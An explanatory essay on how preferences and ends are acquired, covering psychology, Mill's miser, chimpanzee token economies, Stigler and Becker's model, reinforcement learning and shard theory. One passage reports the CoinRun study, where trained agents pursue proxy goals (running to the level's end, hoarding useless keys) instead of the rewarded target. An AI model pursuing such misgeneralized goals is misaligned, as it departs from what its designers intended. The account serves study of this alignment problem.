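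People might instead have learned a simple rule, such as "pick this one". To test this, Luettgau and colleagues had people repeatedly choose two high-value kanji, one strongly and one weakly associated with its food. People later preferred the one with the stronger association, so they were not relying only on a rule. But this preference could have come from their original training, and a rule could still have added to it. For rejected kanji, the strength of the association made no clear difference, so people may have learned to avoid them. The evidence that rejecting a kanji lowers its appeal is also weaker than the evidence that choosing one raises it.

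#### Choices as evidence of preferences

Luettgau and colleagues' results suggest that each choice may alter the preference revealed by the next one, whereas economists often treat a choice as revealing a preference that already existed. Two people who initially liked a middle-value kanji equally could end up ranking it differently because one had been offered it alongside something better and the other alongside something worse.

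Repeated choices can also make a preference look more settled than it was. Suppose a woman is indifferent between two brands of tea and picks one at random. If picking it makes her more likely to pick it again, her later consistency will look like evidence that she preferred it all along. Luettgau and colleagues did not test this case, because their participants practised on kanji of different values. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* offers a related explanation, that decisions depend on earlier ones because people construct an option's value while choosing.

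Researchers can reduce the problem by varying the order in which they offer items and keeping some comparable items out of the early choices. In Luettgau and colleagues' experiments, people's earlier choices also influenced their later ones far less than the value of the associated food did. Someone who infers preferences from choices could therefore still identify strong ones, but could easily misjudge which of two similar things a person preferred before she made any choices.

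## Money, virtue and music: do acquired tastes create new ends?

The preferences in these experiments formed within hours or days. Over a lifetime, people come to care about money, honesty, a craft or a kind of music, and some philosophers and psychologists think association explains this too. On their view, a person can at first want something only as a means and later want it for its own sake. Sceptics reply that her ends never change and she has only found new ways to satisfy them.

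### Hartley and Mill

The English physician David Hartley based his theory of the mind on association in *Observations on Man* (1749). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hartley*, he used "association" first for a bodily process that produces ideas, and then for the way perceptions, thoughts and emotions link and fuse. He concluded that people acquire their moral sense through association rather than being born with it, according to Romantic Circles. If many small pleasures and pains have fused into a single feeling about lying, a person can hate lying without remembering any of them, and her conscience may seem innate.

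In *Utilitarianism* (1863), Mill used association to defend the claim that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end. He held that the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it. This made the claim harder to defend, because he admitted that people also desire money and virtue for their own sake.

He observed that money is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles. Yet some people want to possess it more than they want to spend it, and this desire can grow as their desire for the things money buys fades. Power and fame can become ends in the same way, but money is the clearer example because power and fame seem to bring some immediate pleasure. People also first want virtue as a means to pleasure and, especially, to protection from pain, but they can come to love it even when it brings them no further benefit.

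Mill reconciled these desires with his theory by saying that money and virtue become parts of happiness. Listening to music is likewise part of a music lover's happiness, not a means to some separate happiness. He thought people were fortunate that they could acquire such pleasures, which can last longer than the primitive ones and fill more of a life.

He also recognised that people can keep doing something out of habit after they have stopped wanting it. He hoped that virtue would become a habit, since feelings are too unreliable to guarantee good conduct. So on his account, continuing to pursue something does not show that it has become an end.

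### Moore's objection

The philosopher G. E. Moore attacked this argument in *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). Mill had defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain. Moore asked how coins could be part of a pleasant feeling, and called the idea "contemptible nonsense". He argued that Mill had blurred the distinction between means and ends, on which Mill's own theory depended. Moore thought Mill made this mistake because he had confused what people desire with what is desirable.

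If the miser wants only the pleasure of owning his coins, they are still a means to that pleasure, even though he gets it without spending them. This is a problem for the simplest reply, which is that this pleasure is the part of happiness in question. Mill does give that reply some support, since he says that mere possession makes the miser happy and that people who love virtue take pleasure in being aware of it.

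A better reply is that the miser wants to own the coins, and wants this because association has made the thought of owning them pleasant. The pleasure explains his desire but is not what he desires. This does not confuse means with ends, because the coins were first a means and later became an end. A miser who leaves instructions for his hoard to stay intact after his death fits this description well, since he will not be there to enjoy it. A hedonist would have to say that he wants only the comfort of thinking now that the hoard will stay intact.

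This reply weakens Mill's conclusion. If the miser's end is to own coins, then people do desire something other than happiness, and Mill is left with only the claim that they desire for its own sake only what they find pleasant to think about. He called this a question of fact, to be settled by observing oneself and others, but he also said that desiring a thing and finding it pleasant are two names for the same fact. If they are, no observation could count against his claim. Berridge's evidence that wanting can increase without any increase in pleasure suggests that desiring a thing and finding it pleasant are different. This evidence is not decisive, because a compulsive gambler may enjoy the thought of gambling more than the gambling itself.

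Even the weaker claim allows association to create new ends. Whether happiness is the only thing worth wanting is a separate question.

### Allport's retired sailor

The psychologist Gordon Allport explained acquired motives without linking them to pleasure. In his day, many theories traced every adult motive to a few instincts or childhood needs. William McDougall, for example, attributed both ornament collecting and charitable giving to the parental instinct. Allport (1937) argued in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but then sustain themselves, which he called functional autonomy.

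One of his examples is a man who first went to sea to earn a living and is now a wealthy banker, but still longs for the sea. Another is a musician who began to practise hard because someone insulted his playing, and who now loves his instrument more than anything else. A third is a good workman who can't bring himself to do a careless job, even when nobody will pay him for a better one.

Allport also cited experiments in which rats that had learned a habit while hungry often performed it when full, and rats trained to take a long path to a goal kept using it for a while after they had learned a shorter one. In another study, Willard Olson irritated rats' ears with collodion, a sticky liquid that dries to a film, and the rats tried to clean it off. About a month after the experiment began, the irritation had gone, but the rats still made many of the same movements. Industrial researchers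 had found that workers who sped up for a bonus kept up the pace after the bonus ended.

These experiments show that behaviour can outlast its original purpose, but not that it has acquired a new one. A rat that keeps working for food when it is full may be acting out of habit, as Dickinson's research suggests. People often still like a face after the pairings stop, but this doesn't show what role the liking plays. The sailor is a better example of a new purpose than the rats, because a habit of going to sea would not make a man miss it once he had a desk job.

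#### A hidden reward

The sailor's longing may still depend on something the sea gives him. Perhaps he went to sea for wages but also enjoyed the excitement and the company, and now he wants those. The workman may be avoiding shame. If so, their motives still depend on reward, though a different reward from the original one.

Allport considered a version of this objection in which old cues revive old behaviour. An angler who has always fished in fine weather might feel like fishing when the barometer at home indicates a fine day. Allport replied that this treats people as too passive. People with a strong interest in art notice and remember more about art when they look through a newspaper, so their interest partly determines which cues affect them. This is a reasonable answer to the cue theory, but it doesn't show that the interest would survive if art stopped rewarding them.

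McDougall also objected that if means can turn into motives, well-practised skills such as walking and dressing should become powerful motives, but people mostly walk and dress for other reasons. Allport answered that a skill drives people only while they are still perfecting it. A child learning to walk does it for its own sake, and a musician never finishes learning. However, this answer lets the sceptic propose another hidden reward, since the musician may have a general desire to master things and play the violin only to satisfy it.

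One could test such suggestions by offering the banker excitement and company on land and seeing whether he still missed the sea, but a sceptic could always propose another reward. Even finding the reward that sustains a desire would not prove that the desire is instrumental. A mother's love might fade if her child never responded, yet she may love the child for its own sake.

### Chimpanzees working for tokens

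Money is easier to study in animals, because an experimenter can control everything it buys. In the 1930s John Wolfe gave six young chimpanzees at Yale a vending machine that delivered a grape for each white poker chip. Natural History's *Payday for Primates* (1947), a popular account of his work, reports that the chimpanzees were less interested in the chips than in toys at first. After they learned to buy grapes, three females scrambled for the chips and stole them from one another. They ignored brass discs that fitted the machine but bought nothing.

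The chimpanzees also worked for chips as readily as for grapes. They had to lift a weighted handle to earn each one, and a male called Moos earned 185 chips in ten minutes by lifting an 18-pound handle. Moos and a female called Bimba would work even when they couldn't spend their chips until the next day, but a third chimpanzee, Velt, stopped working if he had to wait an hour.

John Cowles used tokens to reward learning in chimpanzee experiments published in 1937. Brosnan and de Waal (2005) cite his work and another researcher's as evidence that chimpanzees can connect a token with the value of food and respond similarly to tokens and food.

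This looks like the first half of Mill's story, in which a worthless object becomes something an animal will work hard to get, but the chips seem to have remained a means. When different colours bought different things, chimpanzees preferred blue chips, worth two grapes, to white ones, and thirsty chimpanzees passed over both for red ones, which bought water. Yellow chips bought a ride back to the living quarters. When the experimenter put a white rat beside her, a chimpanzee called Bula left the grape machine, paid with a yellow chip and jumped on the experimenter's back. The chimpanzees' preferences among the colours changed with their current needs, much as a revaluation test would require if the chips were a means.

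Wolfe also noticed that Moos and Bimba slowed down as their chips piled up. To test whether they were just tired, he gave Moos 30 chips before work began. Moos lifted the handle only 13 times in ten minutes, though he almost always managed at least 100 when he started with none. Since he wasn't tired at the start, the chips he already had must have reduced his interest in earning more. Mill's miser, by contrast, wants more as he accumulates more. This contrast suggests that Moos did not want chips for their own sake, but it doesn't prove it, because people can have enough of something they value as an end. Someone who values friendship for its own sake, for example, may not want a hundredth friend.

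Natural History also describes a monkey called Trader, who exchanged coloured chips for food in a later experiment. He sometimes handed over green chips, which bought bread he would not eat, and yellow ones, which bought nothing. He usually offered the worthless chips after eating a lot of his favourite food. The magazine's joking explanation is that he traded for the sake of making a deal. If he did, trading itself had become an end for him, though habit or a wish for the experimenter's attention would explain his behaviour just as well.

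The psychologist B. F. Skinner thought people read too much into such experiments. In *Cumulative Record*, he recalls training a rat to behave in a similar way, to show that conditioning could explain the chimpanzees' use of chips without higher mental processes.

A stronger test of whether chips can become an end would be to make them worthless after years of use. If the chimpanzees kept working for chips and guarding them after learning that the machine had closed permanently, they might want the chips for their own sake. The experimenter would then have to rule out habit, for example by testing whether the chimpanzees would learn a completely new task to earn chips.

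### What would make the chips an end

In *In Praise of Desire* (2014), the philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder offer a definition that could help with these cases. They hold that to desire something intrinsically is for one's mind to treat it as a reward, meaning something that drives a particular kind of learning. When a person perceives or thinks that the thing has come about, this contributes to a brain signal that strengthens the tendencies that led to it. They identify this signal with the activity of dopamine cells. In an intrinsic aversion, the mind similarly treats something as a punishment.

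The definition doesn't include where the desire came from. If experience has changed a person's brain so that her team's victory counts as a reward in its own right, she desires it intrinsically, just as a newborn may desire sweetness. Schroeder's earlier example of the child and its mother shows how association might cause such a change.

Arpaly and Schroeder also differ from Mill about the role of pleasure. They think people usually feel pleasure when their desires are satisfied, so the banker enjoys sailing because he wants to sail. On their account, his enjoyment is no evidence that he really wants enjoyment.

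Tokens are a difficult case for the theory, however, because cues that predict a reward can also trigger dopamine cells and teach an animal to value other things, as trained odours do in flies. A chip might therefore produce the learning signal only because it predicts a grape. To count as intrinsically desired, it would have to contribute to the signal in its own right. If a chip's effect depends on the prediction, it should fade once chips can no longer be exchanged for anything and the animal learns that no grapes will follow. If the chip has itself become a reward, some of the effect should remain.

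Critics can also object to defining desire by its effect on learning. If an illness destroyed a woman's ability to learn from rewards but left her other abilities intact, it seems she could still want her children to be happy. Arpaly and Schroeder could reply that the learning signal also affects feeling and motivation, so without it she would soon lose much of what makes a desire recognisable. But that would show only that the signal normally supports desires, not that desires consist of it.

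### Fixed tastes and growing skill

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker proposed that people can acquire a taste without any change in what they want. They complained that economists stop looking for explanations once they attribute a change in behaviour to a change in taste. They preferred to assume that tastes are stable and similar between people, and to look for differences in prices and incomes.

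Their main example comes from the economist Alfred Marshall, who wrote that the more good music someone hears, the stronger her taste for it is likely to become. In their model, she never wants concerts or recordings as such. She uses them, along with her time and skill, to produce something they call music appreciation. Her satisfaction, U, depends on how much music appreciation, M, she produces and on everything else she enjoys, Z:

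U = U(M, Z)

This function never changes. The amount of appreciation depends on the time she gives to music, t, and on her stock of musical skill, S:

M = M(t, S)

More time and more skill both increase M, and skill makes each hour more productive. The stock of skill in turn depends on how much music she has appreciated in the past, and on her education, E:

S = h(past M, E)

Past listening therefore makes present listening more rewarding. Stigler and Becker express this as a fall in the "shadow price" of appreciation, which is what a unit of it costs her even though no shop sells it:

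shadow price = w ÷ MP − A

Here w is the value of an hour of her time, MP is the extra appreciation one more hour produces, and A is the value of the future time she saves because listening today builds her skill. She divides her time and money so that the ratio of the satisfaction from one more unit of M to that from one more unit of Z equals the ratio of their shadow prices. When the shadow price of music appreciation falls, she consumes more of it.

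Suppose an hour of a listener's time is worth $12 and her music appreciation is M = S × t, where S is her skill and t is the hours she listens. As a beginner she has S = 1, so an hour produces one unit of appreciation, which costs $12. If the skill she gains from that unit is worth $3 to her later, its net cost is $9. After years of listening, S reaches 2. An hour now produces two units, so each costs $6 before subtracting the value of any further learning.

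She will therefore want more appreciation. Whether she also spends more hours on music depends on the elasticity of her demand, which is how strongly the amount she wants responds to its price. The table ignores A and assumes that she began with five hours a week.

| Elasticity of demand | Weekly appreciation when S = 2 | Weekly hours when S = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.1 units | 3.5 |
| 1 | 10 units | 5 |
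| 2 | 20 units | 10 |

She looks increasingly devoted to music only if the elasticity is above 1. If it is below 1, she gets more from music than before while spending less time on it.

In the model, heroin has the opposite effect to music. Using it produces euphoria but reduces the user's future capacity for euphoria, S, so the value of that future effect, A, is added to the cost. If repeated use halves S, the price of euphoria doubles. With an elasticity of 0.5, a user who began with five doses and five units of euphoria a week would end up with 7.1 doses and only 3.5 units, although his tastes have not changed. Stigler and Becker conclude that inelastic demand causes heroin addiction rather than resulting from it.

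#### Has the taste changed or the skill?

The model is ingenious, but it may only redescribe a change in taste. Mises Daily argues that Stigler and Becker rule out changes in taste by definition, calling them changes in consumption capital, their name for the stock. Stigler and Becker admit that their assumption can't be proved directly and ask readers to judge it by how much it explains.

Choices alone may not reveal whether a listener's taste or her skill has changed. Suppose her satisfaction from music is 2√M, where M, her appreciation, equals her skill S times her hours of listening t. Her satisfaction is then 2√S × √t, so when S doubles from 1 to 2, the number multiplying √t rises from 2 to about 2.83. Two economists could explain this change differently and still predict the same number of hours. One could say that her taste for appreciation is constant and her skill has doubled, and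 the other that her taste for hours of music has become about 1.41 times as strong.

To tell skill from association, researchers would need to know more than how much she listens. If her skill has grown, she should notice more in the music, and the benefit should carry over to unfamiliar pieces of the same kind. If association has made a piece attractive, she might prefer the recording she heard during a happy summer to a better performance of the same work. *Demand*, a handbook chapter on the economics of the arts, mentions an Italian survey in which people who took part in musical activities listened to all kinds of music, while non-musicians mostly chose popular music. This fits the idea that skill makes more kinds of music enjoyable, but people with broad tastes may also be more likely to take up music.

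The chapter also mentions the theory of "learning by consuming", which holds that people don't know their own tastes at first and discover them by trying things. A woman who comes to love opera may have found out that she is the kind of person who likes it, without having changed her taste or gained any skill.

Whether she has acquired a new end depends partly on how one describes what she wants. If her end is music appreciation, she had it all along, and concerts are still only a means to it, but if her end is to hear Bach's cello suites, she could hardly have had it before she knew they existed. One can always keep someone's ends fixed by describing them more abstractly, until the only end left is satisfaction. But then the theory can't use ends to distinguish someone who loves Bach from someone who loves football, and has to explain the difference as one of skill.

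The miser is a harder case for Stigler and Becker. They could say his hoard produces security, and that years of saving have made him better at getting security from it. This is plausible while he might still need the money, but less so when he has more than he could ever spend and lives in discomfort to avoid touching it.

### Preferences formed by institutions

Samuel Bowles (1998), in *Endogenous Preferences*, argues that markets, workplaces and other institutions affect what people want as well as what they can get. He uses "preferences" to cover values, commitments and habits as well as tastes. People who behave differently under a new institution may only be responding to new incentives. To show that their preferences have changed, one needs evidence that the new behavior continues in other situations.

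Bowles draws on research by the sociologist Melvin Kohn and his colleagues, who found that people whose jobs let them make their own decisions tended to value independence more, for themselves and for their children. People with closely supervised jobs put more emphasis on obedience. Those who already valued independence may have looked for jobs that allowed it, but Kohn's team also followed some of the same workers over ten years and concluded that work and outlook affected each other.

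Stigler and Becker could answer that a worker who makes many decisions becomes good at making them, so independence becomes more rewarding. That explains less well why he would want his daughter to be independent, though he may value her independence as a means to a good job. To find out whether the workplace had given him a new end, one could ask whether he would still want her to think for herself if obedience paid better.

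Bowles's argument matters for policy because economists usually judge an institution by how well it satisfies people's preferences. If the institution also shapes those preferences, economists need to decide whether to judge it by the preferences people had before it or those they have afterwards.

### Brands and people who move

Migrants are useful for studying acquired tastes because they bring their past experience to a place with new shops, prices and advertisements. In *The evolution of brand preferences* (2012), Bronnenberg, Dubé and Gentzkow combined American households' purchase records with information about where people had lived. The leading brand of a packaged product often differs between states. The researchers compared migrants with lifelong residents of the same state to hold current conditions constant and estimate the effect of past experience.

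Bronnenberg and colleagues found that when someone moves to another state, her purchases quickly shift about 60% of the way from her old state's buying pattern to her new state's. The remaining gap closes very slowly, taking more than 20 years to shrink by half. Suppose a brand has 70% of sales in her old state and 30% in her new one. Its share of her purchases would drop from about 70% to 46% soon after she moved, and would still be around 38% two decades later. They estimate that brand preferences explain 40% of the geographic variation in market shares.

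The main worry is that migrants may differ from people who stay. A woman who moves from Ohio to California may already have had unusual tastes for an Ohioan, or may have chosen California because she liked how people live there. Either would make her shopping resemble her new neighbours' as soon as she arrived, which could be mistaken for rapid adjustment. But neither would easily explain why people who moved long ago resemble their new neighbours more than recent arrivals do.

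The results are strong evidence that past experience affects what people buy. The researchers' model treats each consumer as having a stock of past consumption that makes a familiar brand more attractive. One could call this stock capital, as Stigler and Becker would, or a measure of how far the consumer's tastes have changed. Both descriptions again predict the same purchases, so the results can't show whether experience changed people's tastes or added to their capital.

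One version of the stock explanation is less convincing for this kind of product, because following a fugue takes practice and enjoying a particular brand of mayonnaise takes hardly any. Knowledge could still help explain why a newcomer keeps buying her old brand, since she knows it is good and may not want to risk another. After 20 years in a new state, though, she has had plenty of chances to try others, so habit or an association with home seems more likely to explain a preference that lasts so long.

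A blind tasting could help separate these explanations. If migrants preferred their old brand without seeing the label, their experience would have changed how much they enjoyed its flavour. If they preferred it only when they saw the label, the preference would depend on what the brand meant to them or what they believed about it. The experimenter could then tell them that the company had started selling the same product under both names. Someone who had bought the old brand only for its quality should no longer care which jar she picked up. Someone who still paid extra for the familiar brand might want it for its own sake, or for the memory of home.

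## A learning program with a fixed reward and learned values

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which states and actions lead to reward. The programmer decides in advance what counts as reward, and the program learns the value of everything else. A researcher can therefore look up what the program is built to seek for its own sake, but has to guess this for a shopper who is loyal to a brand.

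### From the food back to the cue

Let r be the reward for entering a state, and V the value function's estimate of the reward still to come. Later rewards count for less, and the discount factor, γ (gamma), sets how much less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 1 when it comes on the next step, 0.9 when it comes one step later and 0.81 when it comes a step after that.

Suppose a program moves from a cue to a token and from the token to food. Reaching the food brings the only reward, which is 1, and ends the run. The token is worth 1, because the reward comes on the next step. The cue is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

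The program has to learn these values from experience. In temporal-difference learning, a method associated with the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, it compares its estimate for each state with what it finds one step later:

error = r + γ × V(next state) − V(current state)

change in V(current state) = α × error

As in the Rescorla–Wagner rule, α is the learning rate. The new term, γ × V(next state), lets the program learn from reaching a state with a high learned value as well as from reward. If α is 0.5 and both values start at 0, learning goes as follows.

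| Run | Error on reaching the token | New value of the cue | Error on reaching the food | New value of the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.002 | 0.999 |

The cue gains no value on the first run, because the token still has none when the program reaches it. By the second run the token has some value, so reaching it raises the value of the cue. The rule can therefore account for second-order conditioning, in which a fly comes to prefer a new odour after it is paired with a trained one. The Rescorla–Wagner rule cannot, because under that rule only the outcome itself can produce a positive error.

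The equation also separates reward from learned value, which were hard to tell apart in Wolfe's chimpanzees. In the program, food contributes to the learning signal directly through r, while the token contributes only through V. If a program can desire anything, this one desires the food intrinsically and the token only as a means, on Arpaly and Schroeder's definition.

### When the food stops counting

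Suppose the programmer runs a revaluation test by changing the reward for food to 0 and putting the program back at the cue. Stored values stay at 0.9 and 1 until the program has new experience, but a program that recomputes its values gets 0 for both immediately.

| Runs since the change | Stored value of the cue | Stored value of the token | Recomputed value of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
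| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.675 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.125 | 0 |

After one full run, the program that stores values has reached the food and received nothing, yet it values the cue as highly as before, because the missing reward has lowered only the value of the step just before the food. A person who learned only in this way could find her favourite restaurant closed for good and set out for it just as eagerly the next evening.

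Recomputing avoids this mistake but takes more work. A program with three options at each of ten steps would have 3¹⁰, or 59,049, sequences to consider, whereas using a stored value takes one lookup. Animals seem to use both methods. The rats that approached the salt lever as soon as they needed salt behaved like the program that recomputes.

The token keeps its stored value for a short time after it stops leading to reward. That value is an outdated estimate of how much reward the token leads to, and further experience corrects it, so its persistence doesn't make the token an end in itself.

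### Prediction errors in the brain

In the 1990s, the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded from dopamine cells in monkeys. The cells fired in a burst when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once the monkeys had learned that a light came before the juice, the cells fired at the light instead. If the juice did not arrive, the cells fired less at the moment it was due.

The program's errors follow the same pattern. After training, reaching the food produces an error of 1 − 1 = 0. If the cue appears without warning while the program is in a state worth 0, the error is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the food is missing, the error is 0 − 1 = −1. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) calls the discovery of this resemblance a landmark but notes that the theory remains controversial.

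Researchers can look for a similar shift in people by placing electrodes on the scalp. As its title indicates, *The Reward Positivity Tracks Positive Reward Prediction Errors From Feedback to Cues* (2026) reports that a brain response to good news tracks better-than-expected results first when people receive feedback and then when they see the cue that predicts it. But scalp recordings can't show which cells produced the signal, so they are only indirect evidence about dopamine.

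*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026) reports that, across many conditions, mice learned faster from each pairing in proportion to the time between rewards. Their dopamine responses also changed faster, to a similar degree. As a result, mice did not learn more in an hour when it contained more pairings. This challenges one part of the theory, because most models of this kind learn a little from each pairing and so should learn more from more pairings.

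Suppose one mouse gets a reward every minute for an hour and another gets one every ten minutes. If both have a fixed learning rate of 0.02, the first mouse closes about 70% of the gap between its expectation and the reward after 60 pairings, while the second closes about 11% after six. If the second mouse's learning rate is ten times as high, it closes about 74%, so the two mice learn about the same amount in the hour.

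A prediction-error theory could let the learning rate depend on the time between rewards, but it would then need to explain why. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (2026) describes an alternative model, ANCCR, that does explain this. In ANCCR, when a reward arrives, the animal looks back to identify earlier events as possible causes, and its memory of those events lasts longer when rewards are further apart. Dopamine then signals that something is worth learning about as a cause, instead of signalling a prediction error.

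If ANCCR is right, Arpaly and Schroeder may have to revise their claim about which brain signal makes something a reward. The distinction between reward and learned value would be less affected, because an animal that looks back for the causes of a reward still needs something to count as a reward.

### What a trained agent pursues

The program with the cue and the token is so simple that we can fairly safely conclude from its training that it wants reward, or whatever the programmer rewarded. That conclusion is much less safe for an agent controlled by a large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers. The reward determines how those numbers change during training, but the finished agent acts on the numbers and need not use the reward function at all.

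In a 2022 study, Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and their colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward only for getting the coin, which was at the right-hand end of every training level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

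The reward function was the same throughout. Getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end had always happened together, so training had rewarded both equally. When the researchers placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels, the agent became more likely to go for it.

In another of their games, the agent earned rewards by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so every one was worth picking up. When the researchers supplied plenty of keys and few chests, the agent went on collecting keys it had no use for. This looks like the behaviour of Mill's miser, except that the miser presumably understands that he has more money than he can spend, whereas the agent had never been in a situation where an extra key was useless.

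The CoinRun agent might have been aiming for the end of the level, or it might just have had a habit of moving right. An experimenter could test this with levels that begin on the right and end on the left. An agent aiming for the end should go left, while one with a habit of moving right should run into the right-hand wall.

A revaluation test would not help here. Setting the coin's reward to 0 after training would not change the behavior of an agent that has stopped learning, whether it was pursuing the coin, the end of the level or nothing at all.

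### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022 that human values form in a similar way. According to their shard theory, reward strengthens whatever thoughts led to it, but is not usually what people want. The strengthened thoughts grow into "shards", influences on a person's decisions that become active in particular contexts.

*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes someone whose reward circuits respond when a friend smiles. Her brain reinforces the thoughts that came before the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or to tell a joke, so she becomes more likely to have similar thoughts in similar situations. In time, these learned tendencies form a friendship shard. If the theory is right, she wants her friend's company, not the reward-circuit activity through which she learned to want it.

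David Udell (2022), in *Shard Theory*, illustrates this with a baby and a lollipop. Sugar on the baby's tongue activates reward circuits that his genes built. These circuits are too crude to recognise a lollipop, so they strengthen whatever the brain was doing just before the sugar arrived, perhaps including reaching for a bright red disc. The baby is then more likely to reach for the next red disc he sees, and if this brings more sugar, the tendency, or "shard", grows stronger. If crying gets someone to bring the lollipop closer, crying becomes part of the same shard.

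Because the circuits assign credit so loosely, the baby should come to want many things that tend to accompany sugar. Udell predicts that simple artificial agents will also acquire many such wants, in contrast to the view that an agent ends up with just one. The CoinRun result fits the general idea that agents come to pursue things that accompanied reward. It fits the prediction of many wants less well, since we might expect an agent that wanted both the coin and the end of the level to stop for the coin more often. Perhaps moving right helped at almost every moment of training, while the coin mattered only at the end.

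#### Avoiding a reward

According to Udell, shards can also compete. Someone might turn down a place at a prestigious law school because she expects it to make her more selfish. The shards that control her decision now would lose influence if law school rewarded her selfish tendencies for years. A drinker who avoids bars, but binges whenever he ends up in one, has different shards in control at different times.

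Udell thinks people's refusal of heroin is strong evidence that they don't aim for reward. Many people know that heroin would powerfully activate their reward circuits, yet they refuse it because they can foresee what would happen to everything else they care about. He says this would be inexplicable if reward were their aim. But someone who cared only about reward could also refuse heroin, because addiction may bring years of misery. Suppose heroin gave 10 units of reward now and took away 2 units a year for the next 20 years. Even if future reward were discounted by a factor of 0.9 a year, the total loss would be about 16 units, so refusing would be better.

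A better test would be to offer a mother a harmless device that would give her a lifetime of intense reward if she abandoned her children. If she refused, and not because she doubted the device would work or expected to feel guilty, she would seem to want something besides reward. This is the same kind of case as Ben and his hockey team.

Udell acknowledged that shard theory does not easily explain why people get better at learning from their mistakes. An older person may realise that something she did years ago was wrong, and change as a result, without any new reward or punishment. The crude circuits that trained the baby to reach for a lollipop could not detect such a mistake. Udell thought the theory would probably turn out to be wrong, but that competing theories had little support either.

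#### Values that run in families

In *The heritability of human values* (2022), the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected that shard theory treats people as close to blank slates, born with a few simple reward circuits from which experience builds everything else. But studies of twins and adopted children find that genetic differences explain part of the variation in many values, including political and religious ones. Genetic influence on many traits also increases between childhood and adulthood. Miller argued that this influence should shrink with age if genes only set up those circuits before birth and experience shaped everything else.

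Pope replied in the discussion of Miller's essay that he had never meant to deny this. He guessed that genes explain roughly half of the variation in a typical trait, including values. Shard theory is about how genes have that influence. People learn a concept such as death, and different people's brains probably store it in different cells. Genes therefore can't wire a fear directly to those cells, and have to affect what people fear indirectly.

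Byrnes offered one such way in the same discussion. Suppose a girl inherits reward circuits that would make authoritarian ideas appeal to her, but she grows up without hearing any. As an adult, she meets more people and reads more widely, comes across these ideas, and finds them attractive. Genetic influence on her politics has increased with age, even though she learned all her political views. Byrnes also pointed out that someone may like thousands of particular things, such as a brand of chocolate or a river near home, and there can't be a gene for each. Humans have only about 25,000 genes, while the brain has roughly 100 trillion connections.

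This reply answers much of Miller's objection, because heritability measures how much genetic differences account for differences between people, not how a trait develops. Mathematical ability is partly heritable, although the genome almost certainly doesn't encode algebra. A preference can likewise be both heritable and learned. For example, people who inherit different sensitivities to bitterness might learn different attitudes to coffee after drinking the same number of cups.

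Miller's remaining point is harder to answer. He replied that children predictably encounter certain things, such as gravity or other people, so the brain can evolve to rely on experience for some of its development. Learning that looks open-ended may therefore reliably produce the preferences that natural selection favoured. Finding out whether jealousy, for instance, develops this way would require studying what people are jealous of and when jealousy begins, not just showing that learning contributes to it.

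### Whether innate drives stay in control

In shard theory, learned wants can become fairly independent of the rewards that produced them. Byrnes gives innate drives a more lasting role. In *Valence & Normativity*, he uses "valence" for how good or bad the brain judges a thought to be, and argues that all valence ultimately comes from innate drives. These include drives to avoid pain, eat when hungry and be liked, and probably hundreds of others.

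A thought can get its valence from an innate drive responding at that moment, as when a hungry person starts to eat. Otherwise, the brain guesses the valence from experience, using something like temporal-difference learning. If opening a social media site often leads to a notification that someone liked a post, the thought of opening the site comes to have a similar valence to the notification. Similarly, if thinking about the gym keeps reminding someone of the noise and cold, she may become less keen on it even without going there.

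When no drive intervenes, Byrnes says, the brain's guess becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy. This may be an important difference from the simple program, which treats the absence of reward as a reward of 0. Suppose a woman's brain gives the thought of her old school a valence of 0.8, and the learning rate is 0.5. If the absence of reward counted as 0, thinking about the school once would reduce the valence to 0.4. If the brain instead treats its own guess as correct, the error is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 and the valence stays at 0.8. On this reading of Byrnes's account, a learned attachment could last for decades, but an innate drive could still change it if revisiting the school was miserable.

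Byrnes distinguishes people's goals from their innate drives. A drive is a circuit that produces certain signals in certain situations, while a goal such as getting out of debt is made of learned concepts. So his claim that all valence comes from innate drives is about where valence originates. A woman's wish for justice may get its force from innate social drives, but that doesn't mean she wants justice in order to satisfy them.

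People can also learn attitudes towards their own wants. A smoker who is trying to quit may find the thought of a cigarette attractive and the thought of his craving unpleasant. Which thought influences him more depends partly on what he is paying attention to. Byrnes suggests that what people call their "values" are mostly the wants they like to see in themselves. On this view, someone can sincerely value being a good friend and still be a bad friend.

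#### Sotala's definition

*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) starts from the same distinction between reward and value. Sotala suggests that human values are concepts that group situations in which people have received rewards, and that people come to value these situations for their own sake. The brain records a concept's value partly through the pleasant or unpleasant feeling that accompanies it.

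Such feelings often spread as values do in the program. Someone who is afraid of snakes may turn down a trip to the zoo. Later she may become anxious about any situation where a friend might suggest the zoo, and then about situations that lead to those. At each step, the fear moves to something earlier, as value moved from the food to the token and then to the cue.

Sotala also explains why some activities might be innately rewarding even though they bring no immediate benefit. He describes a simulation by Singh and colleagues in which agents could not improve their evolutionary fitness during the first half of their lives. The researchers searched for the reward function that produced the fittest agents, and the best one rewarded young agents for practising simple skills they would need later. Play may have evolved because it prepares animals for adulthood, but a young animal with this kind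 of reward function would play for its own sake.

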